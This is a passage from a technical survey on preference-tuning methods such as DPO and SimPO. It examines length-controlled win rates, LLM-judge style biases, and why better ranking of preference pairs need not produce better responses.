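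### Formatting, tone and other kinds of style

The length term can't correct for lists, bold type, a friendly tone or unwarranted confidence, except where these vary with length. *From Lists to Emojis* describes how models can exploit format preferences to rank higher on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, and reports that a significant bias can appear even when less than 1% of the data is biased. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges prioritized style over factuality and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction-following.

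Dubois and colleagues point out that the same kind of regression can include other features. Chatbot Arena did this for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled for length and markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, and the ranking changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time, since users may prefer a model because it responds faster.

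Every added feature brings back the problems of length control. Good responses may also be more positive in tone, and Arena acknowledges that its observational analysis can't rule this out. Some uses of style are part of a good answer, like a table when the user asks for a comparison. Confidence is even harder to treat as a feature, because it is appropriate when the response is correct and harmful when it is wrong, so a regression would need labels for which responses are correct.

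A correction can also go too far. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested judges of research ideas by changing the writing style. One correction made the judge more robust to adversarial examples, but its style-bias score was 0.999, compared with 0.566 for an uncorrected judge. The researchers interpret this as over-correction.

A controlled test can show which biases a new judge has before anyone fits a regression. The dataset of *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes padded and truncated responses. A judge that favors length picks the longer response in both cases, while a judge that favors quality picks the uncut response over the truncated one but rejects the padding. Truncation alone can't separate the two kinds of judge, because a truncated response is both shorter and worse. The dataset has only 375 pairs, so it is better suited to screening judges than to ranking them.

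### What a paper should report

The LC calculation leaves every individual verdict unchanged, so it can't remove randomness in the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 5.3% for individual AlpacaEval 2 verdicts. Most of this noise averaged out over the 805 instructions, and the limited sample of prompts remained the main source of uncertainty in the ranking.

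The choice of judge mattered more. Ayyagari checked 15 expected orderings of two models across three benchmarks. Twelve held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them. Length confounded one of the failures, and another disagreement between judges disappeared under one of two length corrections. He recommends using more than one judge, with at least five runs each.

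For a comparison of preference-tuning methods, a useful report would include:

- the raw and LC win rates of the starting model and every tuned model, with the judge and baseline named
- the mean length of each model's responses, and of the baseline's
- the spread of the length differences, along with the share of responses that are shorter than the baseline's
- standard errors for both rates and for the differences between models

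For the LC rate, the standard error should come from a bootstrap that resamples the instructions and refits the regression each time, so that it includes the uncertainty of the fitted coefficients. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses a bootstrap with 1,000 draws for some of its comparisons. The paper's raw and LC rates agree within 1 or 2 points, as one would expect in translation, where the source text largely determines the length.

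Researchers report the spread of response lengths less often than the mean, but it can change how a result should be interpreted. CPO's responses average 3,245 characters. If nearly all of them are long, the LC win rate is mostly extrapolation. If most are of ordinary length and a few are extremely long, the regression has plenty of comparisons near equal length, and the more urgent problem is that the model sometimes doesn't stop.

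## Experiments in which accuracy rises and win rate does not

In 2024, several groups studied how preference accuracy and win rate move relative to each other, using models of 1 to 35 billion parameters. They varied one thing, such as a setting of the loss or the length of training, and measured both scores at every step. Win rate usually rose early and later fell, while the training statistics showed no sign of trouble.

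### SimPO's target margin

SimPO, which rewards a response by its average log-probability per token, has a setting that acts on accuracy almost directly. Its loss for a single pair is

$$-\log \sigma(m - \gamma)$$

where $m$ is the reward margin and $\gamma$ the target margin. The pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(\gamma - m)$. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 1.5, the weight is 0.18 when $\gamma$ is 0 and 0.50 when $\gamma$ is 1.5. A larger $\gamma$ therefore makes training push harder on pairs that are already in the right order. With a $\beta$ of 2, a margin of 1.5 means that the preferred response's tokens are on average about 2.1 times as probable as the dispreferred response's.

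Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with a range of values for $\gamma$. They measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs, which for SimPO is ranking accuracy per token, and the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Accuracy increased with $\gamma$. The LC win rate increased at first and then decreased. They print these win rates for a target margin of zero and for the value they finally chose:

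| Starting model | Training | LC | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | None | 8.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | SimPO, $\gamma$ = 0 | 16.8% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | SimPO, chosen $\gamma$ | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO, $\gamma$ = 0 | 30.9% | 34.2% | 20.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO, chosen $\gamma$ | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% |

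The first model's raw win rate rose by 6.5 points, more than three standard errors, so the rising part of its curve is well supported. On the Instruct model, the target margin made no detectable difference.

The decline in win rate matters more here than the rise, and Meng and colleagues show it as a plotted curve. Two independent runs with win rates near 20% must differ by about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a shallow decline alone would be weak evidence. But they also report that larger values of $\gamma$ lowered the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses and could eventually make the model degenerate, which is harder to dismiss as sampling noise. They recommend a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, whereas a developer who chose $\gamma$ by held-out accuracy would have picked the largest value tested.

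*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later gave each pair its own target margin $\gamma$, larger for pairs the model already separates clearly and smaller for ambiguous ones, with a penalty that keeps the values from spreading too far apart. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised SimPO's LC win rate from 34.1% to 39.0%. The raw win rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%, less than one standard error. If the LC gain is real, it matters which pairs training pushes apart, and average accuracy doesn't measure that.

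### Distance from the reference model

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one epoch. They used the same public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences as in their study of rankings. At each checkpoint, GPT-4 used AlpacaEval's judging setup to compare the policy's responses to 500 prompts with the reference model's. Since the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, its win rate should start near 50%.

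Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. As the weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy continued to rise but win rate declined. The decline began while validation loss was still falling, so stopping at the lowest validation loss, the usual guard against overfitting, would have kept a checkpoint that was past its best win rate. Zhang and Ranganath also conclude from theory that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, so they advise developers to choose checkpoints by some other metric.

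In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how much the reference model counts in the loss. They multiplied its part of the margin by a weight, here called $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g + \lambda c)\big)$$

This is the loss for a single pair. Here $g$ is the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the dispreferred one, and $c$ is again the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response minus its log-probability for the preferred one. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the reference model from the loss. The effect is easiest to see on the earlier worked pair, where $c$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1.

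| $\lambda$ | Loss at the start | Gradient weight at the start | Gradient weight when the ranking turns correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The policy has to close the same gap of 20 in every row. When $\lambda$ is small, the pair keeps a strong influence on training until the policy ranks it correctly, but when $\lambda$ is large, the loss starts low and the pair has little influence. The weight therefore controls how easily DPO can correct the reference model's mistakes.

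Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of $\lambda$, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, for up to five epochs, and evaluated the best model for each. At values of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. The nine models showed the same pattern as the checkpoints when plotted against how far their weights had moved. The two scores rose together near the reference model and diverged further away. The researchers suspect that pushing the margin too far damages writing abilities acquired in pretraining, but these experiments don't test that explanation.

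The evidence is suggestive but limited. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.2 points, so two checkpoints would have to differ by about 6 points to be clearly distinct, unless their results are paired by prompt. The prompts in the main comparison come from the training data, although an appendix plots the same curves for test data. All the win rates come from one dataset and one model. They also appear to be unadjusted for response length, so changes in length could account for part of the rise or fall. But the two experiments changed different things and gave the same pattern, so chance is a less likely explanation.

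### Win rate against KL divergence

The most systematic experiment varied the loss, the size of the model and the strength of the penalty together. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with two related methods, which apply a different function to the same reward margin:

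| Method | Loss for a reward margin $m$ | Effect of a growing margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(m)$ | The loss keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | The loss rises again once the margin exceeds 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | The loss is zero from a margin of 1 upward |

The researchers tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of method and model size, for a total of 63 training runs. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, presented in random order. The researchers also measured the KL divergence from the reference model at the end of the epoch and at four earlier checkpoints. They describe a smaller $\beta$ as a larger KL budget because it allows the policy to move further from the reference model.

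For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. In the runs with large budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually had their best win rate after a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as the divergence grew. The smallest models had low win rates that began to fall almost immediately. IPO was less affected than the other two methods, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline.

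The curves fit a formula that earlier researchers had found for RLHF with a separate reward model. If $s$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, quality follows

$$R(s) = s\,(a - b \log s)$$

The curve has a single peak at $s = e^{a/b - 1}$. This formula had half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in $s$ fit about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the curve rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

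The researchers then plotted the accuracy of the implicit reward against win rate. For DPO and SLiC they found little or no correlation. For IPO they found a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy was not visibly related to win rate. Training loss did not predict win rate any better than accuracy did.

This finding is weaker than a reversal, since it doesn't show that win rate falls when accuracy rises. But we would expect it if accuracy rises steadily while win rate rises and then falls. The two would be positively correlated during the rise and negatively correlated during the fall, so a plot that mixes both parts would show little correlation. The small number of prompts also weakens any correlation, because a win rate near 50% measured from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 points.

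Response length doesn't seem to be the whole cause of the decline. The team repeated the 2.8-billion-parameter runs with a version of DPO that penalizes length. These models had higher win rates after accounting for length, but their win rates still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, with both DPO and SLiC.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar curve in larger models. They tuned Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models on UltraFeedback and on a second collection of more than 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, with six settings for each. They tracked the gap in average log-likelihood per token between preferred and dispreferred responses, rather than accuracy. They then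 used a reward model to score responses to 433 prompts from the tuned models and from other systems, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and converted the scores into a win probability.

The settings that most separated the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses did not produce the best responses. Win probability fell when the gap was very large, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. A high likelihood for the preferred responses did not guarantee quality either. When Shi and colleagues plotted win probability against that likelihood, a quadratic curve fit with about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes, which means it explained over 40% of the variance the line left unexplained.

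They suggest two warning signs that developers can compute from the policy's next-token probabilities. One is a fall in entropy among the ten most probable tokens, meaning the policy concentrates on fewer of them. The other is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes unlikely tokens more common in the output. Both predicted declining performance in their experiments. Because the win probability comes from a reward model, a preference specific to that model could have shaped the curve, but the pattern agrees with results from GPT-4 judges.

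### Tasks with checkable answers

Two studies from 2026 test newer models on tasks whose results a program can check, so they don't need an LLM judge. They don't measure win rate, but they avoid the judge's biases.

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, tuned Qwen3.5-9B to act as a customer-service agent. The agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools to look up or change records in 375 tasks from the benchmark tau2-bench. Tang compared the agent's successful and failed attempts at the same task, found the point where they took different actions, and made a preference pair from the two actions. This yielded 161 pairs. He ran DPO on them in 16 configurations with different values of $\beta$, learning rates and numbers of steps, and gives training statistics for three:

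| Outcome on tau2-bench | Reward of preferred responses | Reward margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall score | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% |
| One domain collapses | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% |
| Severe losses in two domains | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% |

The worst of the three has the highest accuracy and the largest margin. Accuracy could hardly distinguish them, since 93% and 94% of at most 161 pairs differ by only a pair or two, but the implicit reward of the preferred responses did. Tang defines this reward without $\beta$, so a value of −1.16 means that correct actions became about a third as probable as before. He concludes that a positive reward for preferred responses was a more useful guide to choosing a checkpoint than margin or accuracy.

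Some of the differences in outcome are small. The best configuration raised the average task reward from 0.338 to 0.355. In the two domains where Tang counts individual tasks, 40 improved and 25 got worse, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twelve. Tang also chose this configuration as the best of 16 on the same tasks. In the collapse shown in the second row, the banking score fell to 0.01, but it had started at the equivalent of only five or six of the domain's 97 tasks. The study tested one model and has no error bars, so its evidence is stronger for the general point that accuracy can miss serious damage than for the proposed replacement.

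The earlier experiments also cast doubt on that replacement as a general rule. In the summarization runs, Rafailov and colleagues found that the average implicit reward of preferred responses became negative while win rate was still improving. Win rate declined only after the reward had fallen much further, so stopping training as soon as the reward turned negative would have been too early.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, reports the opposite case: the reward of preferred responses looked good, but the model still got much worse. Yuan tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length, with a supervised term added to the loss to keep the preferred responses probable. He trained the model eight times with different random seeds and tested it on three tasks of 160 items each. Before the main runs, he had set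 5 points as the threshold for a meaningful change.

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Write a structured tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Assign a query to one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

By the end of training, the reward margin had grown to about 7, which at a $\beta$ of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of 14 in log-probability per token. Almost all of this difference came from the dispreferred responses, which became about a million times less probable per token. The probability of the preferred responses barely changed, and their final reward was +0.05. The model would therefore have passed Tang's rule despite losing 30 points on the third task. However, the reward on preferred responses is less informative in this setup because the supervised term was there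 to hold it up.

Yuan mainly reports margins, not accuracies, but the pairs were synthetic and easy to tell apart, so accuracy was probably high. The margin on held-out pairs was within 2% of the margin on training pairs, so the model had generalized well by the usual standards.

The losses in the table are differences between tasks, and it would be wrong to read them as a steady decline with margin. On the category task, accuracy was lowest in the middle of training:

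| Average margin | Accuracy | Invalid category | Valid but wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Around a margin of 3, the model began to invent categories, such as one named after a company's quarterly revenue. This problem partly went away, but ordinary misclassification kept increasing. More than a quarter of the total loss had already occurred at a margin of 0.75. Yuan notes that this early loss may come from starting at the full learning rate rather than from the margin.

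The preference pairs contained no examples of the category task, so the decline in performance on it is a side effect of the tuning. Measuring accuracy on more pairs of the same kind couldn't have detected this decline. A win rate might have missed it too, unless the prompts included similar tasks.

The study also shows how measurement can create a false divergence. With strict string matching, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to drop to 61.6% at a margin of 3. The model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and once the scoring accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%. The margin also depended on the number format of the weights. The same trained models had an average margin of about 7 in the 4-bit format used for training and about 3 with the unquantized base model. Experimenters can safely compare margins between two runs only if they measure both the same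 way.

Yuan mentions a related result from Pollanen, who tuned a Llama model with different values of $\beta$ and found a correlation of −0.91 between the reward margin and performance on logic tasks. Pollanen compares separate runs, whereas Yuan follows margins as they grow within each run.

### Cases in which accuracy did predict win rate

The best-known counterexample is SimPO's comparison with DPO. In tests by Meng and colleagues, SimPO had both higher reward accuracy on held-out pairs and higher win rates. On Mistral 7B, its length-controlled win rate was 21.5%, against 15.1% for DPO.

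The two methods' accuracies are hard to compare because each uses a different reward. The methods also differ in whether they normalize for length, use a reference model and set a target margin, and any of these could affect win rate independently of accuracy. The sweep over $\gamma$ is a more direct test because it changes only one setting and keeps the same definition of accuracy. In that sweep, higher accuracy went with a higher win rate only up to the best value of $\gamma$.

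Accuracy is also a better guide when the models differ in capability. In the IPO results, for example, larger models ranked pairs more accurately and wrote better summaries. A developer choosing between a 1-billion- and a 6.9-billion-parameter model would have picked the better one from accuracy alone. But size probably improved both scores independently, so this doesn't imply that raising a given model's accuracy will improve its responses.

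Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together near the reference model, so a gain in accuracy early in a run is a reasonably good sign. It is hard to know when that phase ends, and a safe distance from the reference model measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another. In the summarization experiments, the smallest models began to decline almost at once, while the largest IPO models hardly declined at all. For Mistral 7B, Meng and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ could improve the LC win rate even though it increased the KL divergence, but on Llama-3-8B-Instruct a large $\beta$ sometimes worked better.

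It is also unclear whether the problem persists in larger models. The largest model in any of these experiments has 35 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. In the summarization runs, larger models were less prone to decline, so the problem might shrink with scale. But Shi and colleagues found nearly the same curvature at 35 billion parameters as at 7 billion, so size alone may not remove it.

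## Why better ranking of pairs need not give better responses

One would expect a policy that has learned to tell good responses from bad ones to write better responses itself. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. Training improves the policy's ranking of its training pairs.
2. The improvement carries over to new pairs.
3. The responses the policy writes resemble the responses in those pairs.
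4. The judge shares the labelers' preferences.

A rise in accuracy on held-out pairs is good evidence that the ranking has improved and that the improvement extends to pairs outside the training data, but it is no evidence about what the policy writes or which responses the judge prefers.

### Learning the ranking

Reward accuracy usually rises during DPO, because the loss falls as reward margins grow. Ranking accuracy is harder to raise. Chen and colleagues found that DPO corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model got wrong. Even the best policy under the RLHF objective ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model favors the dispreferred response by more than the reward difference can offset. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if the data contain no such pairs. If the data do contain them, they write, DPO optimizes an advantage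 relative to the reference model instead of agreement with human preferences.

Their claim about equivalence is too strong. The normalizing term in DPO's derivation cancels regardless of which response the best policy favors. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimum even where the condition fails, given unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution. Zhang and Ranganath also treat the two methods as having the same target.

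Real policies can't represent every distribution, however. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so training can't adjust each response separately. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward the policy can express:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

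Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards the policy can express, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $p_{ij}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. The number of comparisons, $n_{ij}$, weights each pair, so the result depends on which pairs are common in the data.

They give an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. With a $\beta$ of 2, DPO then settles at a $\theta$ of 0.5:

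| Response | True reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 33.3% | 50.7% |
| Second | 3 | 33.3% | 18.6% |
| Third | 1 | 33.3% | 30.7% |

The average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.88, and the policy wins only 47.5% of comparisons with its starting point. Yet it has learned the preference for the first response over the third exactly, from unlimited data with no labeling errors. Gopalan and colleagues say the average reward could not have fallen under RLHF. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables that let the loss fit preferences the policy alone can't express. The example proves that this failure is possible, but it doesn't show that the failure is common, because a real model is far more flexible than this one-parameter policy.

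### Carrying the ranking over to new pairs

Held-out pairs would not reveal the problem in this example, because they normally come from the same dataset and have the same imbalance. The policy would have the highest possible accuracy on them. It would do badly only on a set with more comparisons involving the second response.

Improvement in ranking generally carries over to held-out pairs from the same dataset, though not always smoothly. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same 33-billion-parameter model on the same data. During training, the DPO policy's accuracy on held-out pairs fluctuated much more than the reward model's. The tests on new distributions showed that the implicit reward also loses accuracy when prompts or wording change. But these failures lower accuracy, so they can't explain why win rate stalls while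 held-out accuracy is rising.

### Four responses to one prompt

A more likely explanation is that the policy writes responses unlike those in the pairs. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The judge prefers A to the baseline's response with probability 0.7, B with 0.4, C with 0.5 and D with 0.1. In the held-out pair, A is the preferred response and B is the rejected one. The table shows how often the reference model and three possible tuned policies write each response.

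| Policy | A | B | C | D | Ranking of A and B | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | Wrong | 46.0% |
| No gain | 20% | 2% | 58% | 20% | Right | 45.8% |
| Collapse | 8% | 1% | 31% | 60% | Right | 27.5% |
| Real gain | 40% | 4% | 50% | 6% | Right | 55.2% |

The win rate is the sum of each response's probability multiplied by its chance of beating the baseline. In the "no gain" policy, A becomes twice as likely, which adds 7.0 points. B becomes much rarer, which subtracts 7.2 points because B, though mediocre, still won 40% of the time. The small changes from C and D cancel. Training has moved probability from responses that won 41% of the time on average to responses that win 40%.

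The "no gain" and "real gain" policies both write A ten times as often as B, so they have the same reward margin and the same DPO loss, which is 0.55 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The first writes A 20% of the time and the second 40%, but the probability of A affects accuracy and the loss only through its ratio to the probability of B. A policy that ranks the pair correctly could have any win rate from just over 10%, if it almost always writes D, to 70%, if it always writes A.

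More pairs would help if they included the right responses. For example, a pair with C preferred to D would reveal the collapse. But D stands for whatever the policy has begun to write during training, such as repetitive text, and a dataset collected before training may contain nothing like it.

### Likelihood displacement

In the "collapse" policy, the probability of A falls from 10% to 8%, even though the training pair favors A. The margin still grows because the probability of B falls much further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, defined as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin et al. call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

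Better ranking of a pair can fail to give better responses even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned small models to say whether they agree with a statement, then ran DPO on one pair of answers. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts, at the point of the largest fall.

| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
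|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless, though it looks dramatic, because the model only changed how it spells its answer. The other rows are more serious because some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

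A model scores each possible next token by multiplying a hidden representation of the text so far by that token's vector. Training on a pair moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred one's, which raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction. In an invented example with two dimensions, the first measures how negative a word is and the second how common it is as a reply. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (−1, 1), and multiplying it by each vector gives 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes". "Yes" gains the most because the negativity that "No" and "Never" share cancels out in the subtraction.

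For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden representations over the tokens of the preferred and dispreferred responses. A high score means the two responses look similar to the model. In training runs on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, groups with higher scores consistently caused larger drops in the probability of the preferred responses, while low-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement.

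One experiment used DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. Since the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO reduced the loss, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

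This is strong evidence that a policy can learn from its pairs and still behave worse on the same prompts, but weaker evidence about ordinary chat models. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there. The summarization runs support this, since Rafailov and colleagues found that win rate kept improving for a while after the average reward of preferred responses had turned negative.

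### The squeezing effect

Ren (2025) shows in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves most of the freed probability to whatever output was already most likely. This squeezing effect comes from the softmax function, which converts a model's raw scores into probabilities.

In the four-response example, suppose each response has its own raw score and training only pushes down B's probability. A gradient step of size 1 lowers B's score by 0.8 and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, C's by 0.6 and A's and D's by 0.1 each. C's probability rises from 60% to 78%, while A's falls from 10% to 8%. The win rate rises slightly, to 47.8%, because C is a decent response. If the most probable response were bad, the same step would lower the win rate.

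DPO also pushes A up. If each response had its own score, this second push would exactly cancel the changes to C's and D's scores, and A would become more likely. In a language model, responses share parameters, so the cancellation is incomplete. When Ren trained small models with DPO, preferred responses, dispreferred responses and rephrased versions of both all became less likely, even as the margin kept growing. The total log-probability of the tokens the model ranked first at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Such a concentrated policy is more likely to repeat phrases, which is one way a win rate could fall while accuracy rises.

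*3D-Properties* reports a similar pattern in a toy model with four prompts and ten responses. The preferred responses first gained probability, then lost it to responses that appeared in no pair. Yan and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the gradient. When the preferred response is ten times as likely as the dispreferred one, the loss is ten times as sensitive to the dispreferred response's probability as to the preferred one's. This holds for raw probabilities, but the loss is equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities, so the imbalance can't be the full explanation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats displacement and squeezing as the same phenomenon and traces it to negative updates that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply.

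### When the judge and the labelers disagree

A policy that produces more of the responses its labelers prefer can still lose win rate if the judge's preferences differ from theirs. Suppose the judge's preferences for A and B were reversed, so that A beats the baseline 40% of the time and B 70%. The "real gain" policy would then have a win rate of 44.4%, below the reference model's 49.0%.

Disagreement between the labeler and the judge is a more plausible explanation for some experiments than for others. Chen and colleagues trained on human labels and used GPT-4 as the judge. The SimPO experiments used GPT-4 as the labeler and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so a large difference in preferences is less likely.

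Reward accuracy and win rate can conflict even if the labelers and the judge agree completely, because labelers compare two responses, A and B, with each other, whereas the judge compares each with a baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better of two responses is always more likely to beat the baseline, but real preferences can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to the baseline and the baseline to A, then teaching the policy to replace B with A lowers its win rate.

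### Why only a win rate passes both tests

Zhang and Ranganath approach the problem from the other direction, by asking what a valid evaluation of a policy would have to look like. They set two conditions:

- Preference-consistency applies when there is one prompt and both the policy and the baseline always write the same response. The evaluation must then be a strictly increasing function $h$ of the probability that people prefer the policy's response.
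- Prevalence-consistency applies to mixtures. If a policy behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of the first model's score plus 70% of the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of baselines.

They prove that only one family of evaluations meets both conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim b}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

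where $\pi$ is the policy and $b$ the baseline. The proof is short. Any policy is a mixture of policies that each write a single response, so prevalence-consistency reduces its score to an average over single responses. Preference-consistency then fixes the score of each one. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the raw win rate.

Ranking accuracy fails the mixture test. An equal mixture of the reference model and the "no gain" policy from the table writes A 15% of the time and B 11%. The two models have accuracies of 0 and 1 on the pair, so the mixture should score one half, but it scores 1. Its win rate is 45.9%, exactly halfway between the two models' win rates.

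The theorem leaves the choice of $h$ open, and that choice can change which policy scores higher. A policy that writes A 70% of the time and D 30% has a win rate of 52%, compared with 50% for always writing C. If $h$ converts probabilities to log-odds, always writing C scores higher, because log-odds penalize D's very low chances of winning more heavily.

The conditions also refer to a particular set of preferences. If an LLM judge replaces people, then under the theorem a win rate is the right measure of how well a policy satisfies the judge's preferences, however biased they are. The length-controlled win rate doesn't meet the conditions, because it adjusts the judge's verdicts for response length. This is no reason to abandon it when those verdicts are biased.

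### Why a lower loss can mean a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why DPO's loss fails as a substitute for win rate, one of which is that it uses fixed pairs. A change that improves the ranking of those pairs can also move probability to bad responses outside them, as in the "collapse" policy. Generating the pairs from the initial model doesn't solve this, since the policy's responses stop resembling the initial model's as training proceeds.

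The other reason applies even if the pairs are always fresh. DPO's loss measures how well the policy's implicit reward predicts people's choices, not how often people choose the policy's responses. Zhang and Ranganath illustrate this with three responses, where people prefer a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.6. The starting model, which is also the baseline, writes a, b and c 10%, 50% and 40% of the time. One policy changes these shares to 60%, 7% and 33%, and another to 56%, 43% and 1%. The first has the lower loss, 0.59 against 0.64. But the second has a slightly higher win rate, just over 70% compared with 69%, because it almost never writes the worst response, though it writes the best a little less often. It also stays slightly closer to the starting model.

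### Optimizing win rate directly

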